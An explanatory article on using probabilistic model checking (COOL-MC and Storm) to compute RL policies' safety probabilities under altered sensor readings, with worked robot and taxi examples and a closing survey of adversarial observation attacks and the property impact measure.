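# Using probabilistic model checking to measure policy robustness and feature reliance

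## How a policy's safety probability is computed, and what happens when its observations change

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to do something, such as crash, finish a job or lose a message. In *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker list unreliable components, lossy communication and deliberately randomised protocols as typical sources of randomness. A typical use is to check whether a message has at least a 0.89 probability of arriving within five milliseconds.

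More recently, researchers have applied the method to policies. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it currently observes. It is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the network towards those that earn more reward. This process does not bound the risk. A reward can penalise collisions, but Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that it only trades them off against progress and cannot enforce a limit such as one collision in a hundred runs.

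Given a complete probabilistic model of the environment, a model checker can directly compute a trained policy's collision probability. It can then repeat the calculation with the policy's observations altered, for example by rounding a gauge reading, adding sensor errors, or fixing an input at one value. The environment and policy stay the same, so any difference between the two probabilities comes only from the altered observations. That difference measures how robust the policy is to a bad sensor and how much its safety depends on the altered input.

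### A robot at a crossing

Suppose a robot has to cross a road. At each step, the road is clear with probability 0.8 or has a car on it with probability 0.2, independently of earlier steps. The robot can go or wait. If it goes when the road is clear, the probability of a collision is still 0.01, since a car may come round the bend. If it goes when a car is there, the probability is 0.5. If it waits, the state of the road is drawn again at the next step.

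This description is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state; a finite set of actions; and a transition function Tr, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Labels mark the states that matter for the question. An MDP can also include rewards, which are used in training but not in verification.

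The crossing can be modelled with five states. From the start state, the first draw leads to "clear" or "car". The other two states, "collision" and "across", are final, which means the process never leaves them. In larger models, a state is a vector of numbers such as position, fuel level or blood pressure, and each number is a feature. The robot's policy uses one feature, the condition of the road.

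Model checkers read such models in a small language called PRISM, where each action has a guard, a condition that determines the states where the action is available. If we number the states 0 (start), 1 (clear), 2 (car), 3 (collision) and 4 (across), the line for going while a car is there is `[go] s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=3) + 0.5:(s'=4);`.

In an MDP, a policy chooses which action to take in each state. The robot's policy is to go when it sees "clear" and wait when it sees "car". This policy is deterministic, because the same observation always produces the same action, and memoryless, because the action depends only on the current observation. Fixing the policy leaves only the environment's randomness, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has exactly one probability distribution over next states. The literature calls this the induced discrete-time Markov chain, or induced DTMC.

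Write O for the function that turns the true state into what the policy observes, and π for the policy. In a paper on hospital treatment, Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, then defines the chain's transition probabilities as

Tr(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′).

The true state s appears twice in this formula. It determines where each action can lead, and it affects the policy's choice of action only through the observation O(s). A faulty sensor can affect the result only by changing O(s).

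### Building the chain

COOL-MC, an open-source tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) based on the model checker Storm, builds the policy's Markov chain step by step from the initial state. It passes the state's observation to the policy, gets an action back, and adds only the successors that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new successor until no new states appear. Building the whole MDP first and then removing every action the policy does not take would be wasteful for large models, and often impossible.

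For the robot with a correct sensor, the start state leads to "clear" with probability 0.8 and to "car" with probability 0.2. In "clear" the policy goes, so the tool adds "collision" with probability 0.01 and "across" with probability 0.99. In "car" the policy waits, which leads back to "clear" with probability 0.8 and to "car" again with probability 0.2. The chain does not include the transitions for waiting on a clear road or for going in front of a car.

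In larger models, this reduction can determine whether the calculation is possible. Gross and colleagues have an agent dodge two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The full MDP has 1,077,628 states and about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. The chain induced by a trained policy still has a million states but only 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. On a 12-by-12 grid, the calculation failed even for the chain. In a small stock-trading model, the number of states also fell, from 14,760 to 130.

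If the policy picks an action that is not available in the current state, COOL-MC replaces it with the first available action in alphabetical order. A policy with a false observation may well pick an unavailable action, so some of the measured effect of a bad sensor can come from this replacement rule.

### Asking for a probability

The question is written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in 1994. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, holds for a run of the chain if φ is true in some state. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, holds if the run reaches a state where ψ is true and φ is true in every state before it. Either operator can have a step bound. For example, ◇≤100 collision means that a collision occurs within 100 steps.

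A PCTL formula is either true or false of a given chain. For example, P≤0.01(◇ collision) means that the probability of a collision is at most 0.01. Model checkers can also return the probability itself. The paper on weight-space programming writes this request as P(◇ collision) and calls it a PCTL query. A safety probability is the answer to such a query for a stated event and a given policy.

To answer it, let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a collision from state s. In "collision" this is 1 and in "across" it is 0. In every other state it is the average of the successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities:

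- x(clear) = 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0 = 0.01
- x(car) = 0.8 · x(clear) + 0.2 · x(car)
- x(start) = 0.8 · x(clear) + 0.2 · x(car)

The second equation gives x(car) = 0.01, and the third then gives x(start) = 0.01. Waiting for the car to pass delays the risk but does not increase it.

*Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) describes reachability probabilities as the unique solution of such a linear equation system. The equations alone don't always have a unique solution, however. If the robot never goes, its two equations require only that x(clear) and x(car) be equal, so any shared value satisfies them. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a method that first searches the graph and assigns 0 to every state with no path to the target before solving the equations.

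When the number of steps is bounded, the probability can be computed without solving equations. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Advanced model checking* give a recursion in which the probability of success within h steps is the weighted average of the successors' probabilities within h − 1 steps. A computer only has to multiply a matrix by a vector h times. If the first draw counts as a step, the robot's collision probability is 0.008 within two steps, 0.0096 within three and 0.00992 within four, and it approaches 0.01 as the number of steps grows.

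### What "exact" means

Papers in this field often call the resulting probability exact, meaning that it has no sampling error. Someone who simulated a thousand crossings with a correct sensor would count about ten collisions, give or take three, and could not tell a collision probability of 0.010 from one of 0.012. A model checker takes no samples and computes the probability from the whole chain, including branches that a simulation would almost never visit.

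The computed probability can still be slightly wrong. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives two reasons. Computers store most decimal fractions with a tiny error (about 5 · 10⁻¹⁸ for 0.1), and these errors add up in long calculations. The more serious problem is with the standard solver, value iteration, which improves an estimate round by round. Most tools stop it using a rule that does not guarantee the estimate is as close to the true value as the user requested. Storm has alternatives that approach the true value from above and below. It can also calculate with fractions, which avoids numerical error altogether, but *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) warns that such algorithms only work for relatively small models.

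Volk and colleagues used three different solvers, at Storm's default precision of one in a million, to compute the best achievable chance of winning a children's board game. The answers ranged from 0.6313573 to 0.6313577. When they loosened the precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.58. At default settings, numerical error is therefore negligible when two safety probabilities differ by a percentage point, but it could account for a difference in the seventh decimal.

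Errors in the model itself are a much bigger concern, because every result depends on transition probabilities that are often estimated from data. In the same board game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die face range from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning was 0.63 with a fair die, but it could be as low as 0.43 if the uncertainty worked against the player and as high as 0.80 if it worked in the player's favour.

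How much a modelling error matters also depends on what the policy does. The robot with a correct sensor never goes in front of a car, so its collision probability is 0.01 however common cars are and however dangerous it would be to step out in front of one. A robot that goes at the first step without looking has a collision probability of 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.108, which would rise to 0.157 if cars were there 30% of the time instead of 20%. False observations push a policy into situations that it normally avoids, and the modeller may have had the least data about those situations, so a model that is good enough for the policy as trained can be too crude for the same policy with a broken sensor.

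### Which policies can be checked

COOL-MC only queries the policy, one state at a time, and doesn't need to analyse its inner workings. The policy can therefore be a neural network with any number of layers, a lookup table or a decision tree. The method requires a finite model with discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory.

The policy need not be deterministic. Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then draw one at random. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, handle these by weighting each action's transition probabilities by the probability that the policy picks that action, then summing over all actions. If the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, then "up" adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state.

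Following only the policy's most likely action in each state can give a badly wrong safety probability. In a model of the video game *Crazy Climber*, where a climber has to avoid falling objects, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the correct calculation for the same policy gave 1. The probability is 1 because, without a time limit, a small chance of a bad action keeps recurring. The correct calculation takes longer because following more actions leads to more states. In this case, it covered 40,960 states instead of 8,192 and took 1,313 seconds instead of 146.

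A language model that chooses an action at each step can replace the network. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn each state into a prompt that describes the task and the current situation, send it to the model, and parse the reply into an action. A reply that contains no valid action triggers a default action or an error. They treat the prompt, model and parser together as the policy being verified, so a reworded prompt is a new policy.

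The researchers tested five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three toy tasks. In one of these, Frozen Lake, the model has to cross a slippery 4-by-4 grid with holes in the ice. Four of the five models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. These results can't be used to judge the models of late 2026, but the method's practical obstacles are less out of date. The method requires the language model to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, which the researchers ensured by fixing the random seed. The model also has to answer once for every reachable state, which took one reasoning model more than four hours on a grid with 17 states.

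Newer models have done better in a different role, writing the weights of small policy networks directly as numbers, without training the networks. In the weight-space experiments of November 2026, Gross had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, do this. All 18 networks for the three basic tasks reached the best probability any policy could achieve.

The same experiments give a good reason to compute probabilities instead of counting correct decisions. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. An early version of one network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Repairs by the language model raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The few remaining mistakes were on the taxi's route,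 while most of the earlier ones had been in states it never visited.

Memory is the main obstacle for language-model agents as people use them, because an agent that keeps notes or can look back at its earlier steps does not have a memoryless policy. The standard remedy is to make the memory part of the state. In the formal models that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys, a state consists of the task, the agent's memory and the history of its tool calls. But each distinct history then becomes a separate state, so the number of states grows very fast. Another line of work, which includes *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), checks the text that a language model generates, without considering an environment.

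### Changing what the policy observes

An observation map is a function placed between the true state and the policy. It alters only O in the formula for the induced chain, so only the policy's choice of action in each true state can change. Cars remain as frequent as before and as dangerous to a robot that goes, and a collision still counts as a collision whatever the sensor shows.

The tool has to build a new chain for each map, because a policy with altered observations may reach states it did not reach before. Building the chain is the slow step, taking 3,106 seconds on the 10-by-10 grid, compared with 226 seconds for solving it.

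The type of model produced depends on whether the observations are altered by a fixed map, by random noise, or by substituting a set of readings, any of which may occur. The table gives the results for the crossing.

| Sensor | Robot's action on a clear road | Robot's action when a car is there | Collision probability | Probability of crossing safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | go | wait | 0.01 | 0.99 |
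| Always "clear" | go | go | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| Readings swapped | wait | go | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "car" | wait | wait | 0 | 0 |
| Each reading flips with probability 0.1 | go with probability 0.9 | go with probability 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.977 |
| Any reading possible | go or wait | go or wait | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |

A fixed map always replaces a given reading with the same value. The policy still picks one action in each state, so the result is another Markov chain. With two possible readings there are four such maps, including the one that changes nothing, and the first four rows of the table show them. Feature remapping is a fixed map on one component of the state. Gross and colleagues used it to give a taxi a coarser fuel gauge.

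Random noise draws the reading from a probability distribution that depends on the true state. Each action then has some probability of being the one the policy takes, and the transition probabilities mix just as they do for a stochastic policy. Suppose each reading flips with probability q, independently at every step, and let x be the collision probability before a draw. With probability 0.8 the road is clear. The robot then goes with probability 1 − q, at a risk of 0.01, and otherwise waits and faces x again. With probability 0.2 a car is there, and the robot goes with probability q, at a risk of 0.5, and otherwise waits. So

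x = 0.8 · [(1 − q) · 0.01 + q · x] + 0.2 · [q · 0.5 + (1 − q) · x],

and therefore x = (0.008 + 0.092q) / (0.8 − 0.6q).

At q = 0 this is 0.01. At q = 0.1 it is about 0.023, so one wrong reading in ten more than doubles the risk. At q = 0.5 the reading is unrelated to the road, and the probability is 0.108, the same as for the sensor that always shows "clear". At q = 1 every reading is wrong and the probability is 0.5.

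Storm can produce such formulas with q left as a symbol, so there is no need to build a new chain for every noise level. But the formulas quickly become unwieldy. Volk and colleagues' formula for a simplified, 90-state version of their board game was already very large.

The collision probability depends heavily on the flips being independent. If one sensor in ten were instead permanently wired backwards, the chance that the first reading is wrong would still be 0.1, but the collision probability would be 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.059, more than twice the figure for independent flips. A robot with occasional sensor errors usually reads the road correctly when it goes, but one with a backwards sensor waits while the road is clear and goes when a car arrives. Real faults often persist, and modeling one requires including the fault in the state, not just setting a noise rate.

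If nobody knows how the sensor errs, or if an opponent controls it, one can list only the readings possible in each state, without probabilities. The policy then allows every action it would take for any of those readings. Such a policy is called permissive. It leaves choices open, so the result is again an MDP, not a chain. The model checker returns the lowest and highest probability over all ways of making those choices. For a sensor that may show anything, these are 0 and 0.5. Feature abstraction, also part of COOL-MC, works this way on groups of neighbouring values.

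For eventually and until probabilities, the range covers fixed maps as well as errors that are chosen at random or depend on what happened earlier. It therefore includes both the noisy sensor and the one wired backwards at the factory. The range may be wide and its upper end unrealistic, since the upper end assumes an error chosen with full knowledge of the true state. Any real information about the sensor narrows the range. If the sensor is reliable on a clear road and may show anything when a car is there, the collision probability lies between 0.01 and 0.108. If it is reliable when a car is there and may show anything on a clear road, the highest value is 0.01, so only missed cars can raise this robot's collision probability above 0.01.

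The model checker keeps the policy fixed when the sensor changes, so these figures do not measure how much information the sensor still provides. A sensor with swapped readings is as informative as a correct one, and a robot trained with it would learn to go on "car" and have a collision probability of 0.01. The value of 0.5 is for a policy trained with the correct sensor and then run with the swapped one. The sensor that always shows "clear" does destroy the information, and no policy that eventually crosses could achieve a collision probability below 0.108 with it. Keeping the policy fixed is the right test for a sudden fault or an attack, but it is too pessimistic for a planned hardware change, because one would normally retrain the policy.

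A sensor that always shows "car" lowers the collision probability to 0, below the probability with a correct sensor, because the robot never leaves the kerb. The same input can therefore seem vital or harmful, depending on the constant that replaces it. This affects any method that measures reliance by switching an input off, including feature pruning, which cuts an input's connections to the network.

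Something similar happened in the language-model experiments on Frozen Lake. One model, Mistral, fell into the water with probability 0, far better than the network trained by reinforcement learning. But its chain had only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven. These results are consistent with a policy that always chooses "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge of the grid. Gross and colleagues computed only the probability of falling into the water. The probability of reaching the goal without falling in, P(¬water U goal), would also have been 0.

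## A taxi with a coarse fuel gauge

Feature remapping and feature abstraction both date from 2022, when Gross and colleagues introduced COOL-MC. They demonstrated the two tests on a taxi that has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They justified the tests by noting that a company may want to use one trained policy in cars with different tanks, or that its cars may lack an exact fuel gauge.

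### The task and the two policies

The taxi can drive north, east, south or west on a grid, and pick up or drop off a passenger. The policy observes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and destination, whether the passenger is on board, the number of finished jobs and the fuel level. The tank holds 10 units. After each job, a new passenger appears at random at one of several fixed places. The run ends after two jobs or when the tank is empty. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) use the same task in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* and add that the taxi refuels by driving to one particular cell.

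In training, the penalty for most steps is 21 points plus the distance to the passenger or, once the passenger is on board, to the destination. The penalty is 21 points for a pick-up and zero for a successful drop-off. None of these penalties depends on the fuel level, so the average penalty is a poor guide to the risk of running out of fuel.

Gross and colleagues trained two networks of the same size, policy B for 37,000 episodes and policy C for 60,000. The best average penalty over 100 episodes was 1,473 points for B and 1,220 for C. For each policy, they then computed the probability that the taxi runs out of fuel, P(◇ empty), and the probability that it finishes both jobs, P(◇ jobs = 2). For policy C, with a tank of 10 and an exact gauge, these probabilities were 0 and 1. The full MDP has 8,576 states, but policy C's chain has only 252, and COOL-MC built this chain in under five seconds.

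Asking only the first question can mislead, as it did on Frozen Lake. In their 2025 tests of small language models, Gross and colleagues asked only about fuel in the taxi task, and two of the five models never ran out of fuel. But in these two models' chains, with 6 and 11 states, every state had exactly one successor. Finishing a job leads to several possible successors, because the next passenger's location is random, so neither taxi can have finished a job. The prompt, however, had told the models only to avoid running out of fuel.

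### One fixed misreading

To define feature remapping, split the state into the fuel level i and everything else, q. A function μ assigns each true fuel level the level that the policy sees. The policy π then becomes a new policy τ:

τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

The car still burns fuel from the true level i. In Gross and colleagues' example, the gauge shows 6 for every level from 6 to 10 and the true level below that, so μ(i) is the smaller of i and 6. They call this an abstract fuel level of 6.

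They computed both probabilities for both policies in three settings. In the first, they varied the tank size from 4 to 10 and left the gauge exact. In the second, they kept the tank size at 10 and varied the abstract fuel level over the same range. In the third, they fixed the abstract fuel level and varied the tank size. They published the results as curves, without a table of values, but some of them follow from the definitions.

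A smaller tank changes the environment, and with a tank of 4 some trips may be impossible for any policy, so a low probability of finishing both jobs would not prove that the policy is bad. The full taxi model is small enough that Storm could check this by computing the highest probability any policy can achieve with that tank. Remapping the gauge does not change the environment. Policy C finishes both jobs with certainty when the gauge is exact, so any lower probability with a remapped gauge comes from the policy's response to the false readings. In the third setting, an abstract level of 6 makes no difference to a car whose tank holds 6 or less, because its gauge is always exact.

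The capped gauge never shows more fuel than there is. Suppose each move burns one unit. The taxi must then pass through level 6 before it runs out, and from there until it next refuels, the gauge shows the correct level. If the taxi never runs out under the original policy from any situation with 6 units left, it never runs out with the capped gauge either.

That condition is hard to meet, because the capped gauge can lead the taxi into situations that the original policy never reaches. For example, the policy may send the taxi from one cell to the next at a reading of 6, and back again at the same reading. With an exact gauge, the falling fuel level could break this loop after a move or two. With the capped gauge, a taxi with a full tank keeps going back and forth until it has burned five units. If the policy heads for the station whenever it is nearby and the gauge shows 6, the taxi may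 keep refuelling forever, so that it never runs out of fuel but never finishes its jobs.

Other remappings can dangerously overstate the remaining fuel. *MC PIA*, the documentation for a later branch of the tool, describes an option that rounds each value to the nearest one on a list. If the list for fuel were 0, 2 and 10, the gauge would read 10 when the taxi had 7 units left.

### Any reading in a group

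Feature abstraction requires less knowledge of the gauge. It divides the fuel levels into groups and allows every action that the policy would take for some level in the right group. If K is the group that contains the true level i, then

τ(q, i) = ⋃ π(q, k), taken over all k in K.

This τ is a permissive policy, so the result is an MDP with a lowest and a highest probability of running out of fuel.

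Permissive policies come from research on designing controllers. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for designing controllers that still work when an action unexpectedly becomes unavailable. The method looks for a policy that allows as many actions as possible while guaranteeing a stated requirement whichever of them the controller takes. In one example, a robot needs 3.5 moves on average to reach its goal if it first goes south, and 5 if it first goes east. If the requirement is an average of at most 5 moves, the policy can allow both. COOL-MC instead starts with a permissive policy, whose allowed actions are determined by the coarse gauge, and computes how bad the result can be.

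A made-up example shows how the two tests differ. Suppose the taxi has 8 units of fuel when its next job comes in, and the passenger is equally likely to be far away or nearby. The risk of running out on this job depends on the action the policy picks, and so on the gauge reading:

| Gauge reading | Risk with a far passenger | Risk with a near passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

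With an exact gauge, the probability of running out is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. If the gauge always shows 8 as 10, the probability is 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.10. Feature abstraction with the group 8 to 10 gives a range of 0 to 0.15. The upper end requires a gauge that reads high when the passenger is far away and low when the passenger is near.

A fixed remapping that stays within the groups cannot fall outside this range. If μ(i) is always in the same group as i, then π(q, μ(i)) is one of the actions in τ(q, i). The remapped policy therefore takes an allowed action in every state, so it is one of the policies already included in the model checker's calculation. (This assumes that both tests treat unavailable actions alike.) For the group 6 to 10 alone, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 such remappings, and a single calculation of the highest probability covers them all. If that probability is acceptable,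 there is no need to find out how the gauge rounds.

The reverse does not hold. In the example, no fixed remapping gives 0.15 or 0, because a fixed remapping assigns the same reading to 8 units wherever the passenger is.

Remapping thus assumes that the same true level always gives the same reading. Abstraction assumes only that the reading stays in the right group, so the reading for a given level may differ between places or between visits to the same place. Errors that depend on what happened earlier do not widen the range because, as Dräger and colleagues point out, for the probability of reaching a state, an opponent with a memory can do the controller no more harm than one without.

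The errors of an ordinary faulty gauge don't depend on where the passenger is. If the gauge reads high at random with probability r, the probability of running out of fuel in the example is 0.05 + 0.05r, which never exceeds 0.10. The highest probability of 0.15 is therefore a reason to look more closely at the gauge, but it doesn't predict how often the taxi will run out.

### Why smaller groups give tighter bounds

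Gross and colleagues label each group by its lowest level, which they call the starting range. A starting range of 8 merges levels 8, 9 and 10, and a starting range of 4 merges levels 4 to 10, so a larger starting range means a smaller group. They observe that the lowest and highest probabilities lie closer together for larger starting ranges.

Every action allowed when the tool merges levels 8 to 10 is also allowed when it merges levels 6 to 10. The larger group can only add options, so the lowest probability cannot rise and the highest cannot fall. Suppose a reading of 7 would lead the policy to an action with a risk of 0.4 when the passenger is far away. Adding level 7 to the group would then raise the highest probability from 0.15 to at least 0.5 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.25. If the range starts at 10, the group contains only that level, and both bounds equal the exact probability.

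The groups need to match the real gauge's errors. With the group 8 to 10, a full tank can read as 8, but a level of 8 cannot read as 7. If the real gauge can be off by one in either direction, its errors can cross the boundary of every group. For such errors, one can allow all readings within a fixed distance of the true level, as Gross, Simão and colleagues did to find the worst possible attack on a sensor.

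### Two meanings of "lumping"

The names of these tests vary between papers. In 2022, Gross and colleagues wrote that a permissive policy "lumps" fuel levels together, by which they meant feature abstraction. In a 2026 paper on bridge maintenance, Gross used "feature lumping" to mean replacing each condition rating with one representative value, which is feature remapping. The tool's `abstract_features` option also performs remapping, despite its name.

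| | Feature remapping | Feature abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy sees | one fixed value for each true value | any value in the group |
| Resulting model | Markov chain | MDP |
| Result | one probability | lowest and highest probability |
| Option in COOL-MC | `abstract_features` | `permissive_input` |
| "Lumping" in | the 2026 bridge paper | the 2022 tool paper |

The quickest way to tell which test a paper used is to check whether it reports a single probability, which points to remapping, or a pair of bounds, which points to abstraction.

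### How large a model the tool can handle

The taxi model is small, so Gross and colleagues tested the tool's limits on the task with two moving obstacles, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Grid | States, full MDP | Transitions, full MDP | States, policy's chain | Transitions, policy's chain | Time to build chain | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
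| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s | failed |

Storm ran out of memory on the smallest of these full MDPs. On the two grids that COOL-MC could handle, building the chain took more than 90% of the total time.

Fixing the policy hardly reduced the number of states. On a grid with n cells per side, the agent and the two obstacles each have n² possible positions, so there are n⁶ arrangements. The chains have 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶ states, which suggests the policy can lead to every arrangement. The number of transitions fell by a factor of four, because the chain contains one action per state instead of four. Going from 10 to 12 cells per side triples the number of states, so a somewhat larger computer would only allow a slightly larger grid.

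The size of the chain also depends on the policy. *MC PIA* reports a run on the same 10-by-10 grid with a policy trained for only two episodes. The tool took 96 seconds to build the chain, which had 100,000 states, exactly a tenth of the possible arrangements. We would expect that number if the agent moved only along a single row or column.

Tests that allow several actions per state shrink the model less. For each state, the tool has to run the policy on every reading in the group and add the successors of every action the policy returns. Some of these successors are states that the original policy never reaches, and the tool has to expand them in the same way. If all four actions were allowed everywhere on the 10-by-10 grid, the result would be the full MDP, which was too large for Storm. Gross, Simão and colleagues also conclude that tests which build a Markov chain can handle larger models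 before memory runs out.

On small models, the extra actions do not always slow the test down. In a collision-avoidance task, the permissive test took 65 seconds, while a test that built a chain under attack took 213 seconds, possibly because it had to compute an attack for every state.

Verifying a permissive policy can also take less computation than verifying the full MDP. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several networks that behave identically but rely on different features. They found that permissive policies derived from these networks reduced the computation needed for verification without worsening the best achievable result.

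The figures in the table are from 2022, and later case studies have not checked much larger models. In a 2026 paper on ordering blood platelets, Gross and colleagues checked a full MDP with 1,684,220 states on a machine with 16 GB of memory. This MDP has more states than the 10-by-10 grid but only about a sixth as many transitions (20 million). The trained policy's chain has 5,209 states.

The bridge paper gives a better idea of how long a remapping test takes today. On a machine with the same amount of memory, COOL-MC took 44 to 57 seconds to compute the probability of using up the maintenance budget in a chain of 27,033 states. When Gross fixed one feature at a false value, the same calculation took 1,788 to 2,540 seconds, although the chains had at most 27,210 states. Testing a policy on many false readings can therefore take hours, even when the model is small.

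## Targeted attacks on single sensors and the exact worst case

A gauge that rounds makes the same error wherever the taxi is, but an attacker who controls the sensor can choose each false reading to suit the situation, and so can do more damage with errors of the same size. Researchers have studied such attacks on trained policies since 2017, mostly measuring the damage as lost reward. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Gross, Simão and colleagues instead measured the change in the probability of a chosen event, and also computed the largest change that any small error in one feature can cause.

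An attack is small, or ε-bounded, if it never moves a feature's reading more than ε (epsilon) from the true value. The features in these models are whole numbers, so with ε = 1 a true fuel level of 6 can read as 5, 6 or 7.

### Attacks that lower the reward

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from image classification, and Huang and colleagues first used it against trained policies in 2017. Let θ be the network's weights, s the true state and a = π(s) the action the policy would take there. The method needs a loss J(θ, s, a), which is small when the network strongly favours a. The gradient of this loss shows, for each feature, whether raising or lowering it would make the network favour a less. FGSM then moves every feature by ε in that direction:

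δ(s) = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, a)).

This takes only one gradient calculation per state, but the gradient describes the network's response to tiny changes, and a change of a whole unit may have a different effect. FGSM is also designed only to change the current action, regardless of where the new one leads.

Later attacks were more selective. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) presents one that falsifies the observation only when this is likely to be effective, and so needs about a quarter as many false observations. It also presents the "enchanting attack", which uses a planning algorithm and a generative model to lure the agent to a state the attacker chooses.

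*Adversarial Attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning with Static Reward Impact Map* (Chan, Wang and Yeung, 2020) describes a way to find the part of the observation where an attack reduces the reward most. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), the attacker runs the policy for several episodes while attacking one subset of the features, records how much the reward drops, and repeats this for the other subsets. The attacker then targets the subset with the largest drop. If each subset contains a single feature, the map gives the reward drop for each feature.

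None of these attacks is guaranteed to be the worst possible. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed how to find one that is. The policy is fixed, so for the attacker it is just another part of the environment. The attacker therefore faces an MDP of her own, whose states are the true states and whose actions are the false readings s̄ within distance ε. If she shows s̄ in state s, the next state is s′ with probability

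P̄(s′ | s, s̄) = Σₐ π(a | s̄) · P(s′ | s, a).

The attacker's reward depends on her goal, which may be to minimize the agent's reward or to steer the agent into a set of bad states. If she knows the policy and the environment, she can solve this MDP to obtain an optimal attack.

Russo and Proutiere compared the attacks on a 6-by-6 grid, where an agent had to reach either of two opposite corners and the attacker could shift its observed position by one cell. Under the optimal attack, the agent never reached either corner from 27 of the 34 possible starting cells, compared with 10 under an attack modelled on Huang and colleagues' FGSM. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the attacker's MDP was too large to solve, so they trained an attack with reinforcement learning. It cut the agent's performance by 49.9% on average, compared with 14.5% for a gradient attack of the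 same size.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the name state-adversarial MDP for an MDP together with a set B(s) of readings the attacker may show in each state s. They proved that the lowest expected reward V to which an attacker can reduce a fixed policy satisfies

V(s) = min over s̄ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̄) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

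where R is the reward and γ < 1 gives later rewards less weight. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the solution.

The calculation is this simple only because the policy is fixed. Zhang and colleagues also considered how to find a policy that does best against its own worst attacker. Such a policy may have to choose actions at random, and sometimes no single memoryless policy is best from every state.

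The experiments also show that a weak attack can make a policy look more robust than it is. A policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, earned an average reward of 4,620. An attack guided by the value estimates from the policy's training reduced this only to 4,589. A stronger attack, which used new value estimates learned from the finished policy's behavior, reduced it to 914.

The damage a trained attack causes is only a lower bound on the worst case. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out that training can find the optimal attack but may become intractable when there are many states.

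"Robust" has a second meaning in this literature. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent observes the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with robustness to false observations.

### Attacking a chosen event

A drop in reward doesn't identify what went wrong. An attack that lowers the taxi's reward may stop it from transporting passengers, but Gross and colleagues point out that the attacker cannot choose whether a passenger is never picked up or is picked up but never arrives. In PCTL, these failures are separate events, each with its own probability.

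Their measure, property impact, takes a policy, a PCTL query, one feature and a value of ε. The calculation has four steps:

1. Build the policy's Markov chain with correct observations and compute the probability r that the query asks for.
2. Build the chain again, but in every reachable state shift the chosen feature by ε in the direction FGSM gives. Pass this false state to the policy and follow the action it returns from the true state.
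3. Compute the probability r′ for the new chain.
4. Take the absolute difference |r′ − r|.

Repeating this for every feature shows which sensor to attack. The property impact attack (PIA) uses the feature with the largest value.

The method adapts Chan and colleagues' reward impact map, replacing the reward with a model-checked probability. Gross and colleagues compared the two measures on a simplified version of Freeway, a video game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, and got similar results. This is a useful check on the implementation but little more, because the chicken's only reward is one point for getting across, which makes its average reward nearly the same as its probability of crossing.

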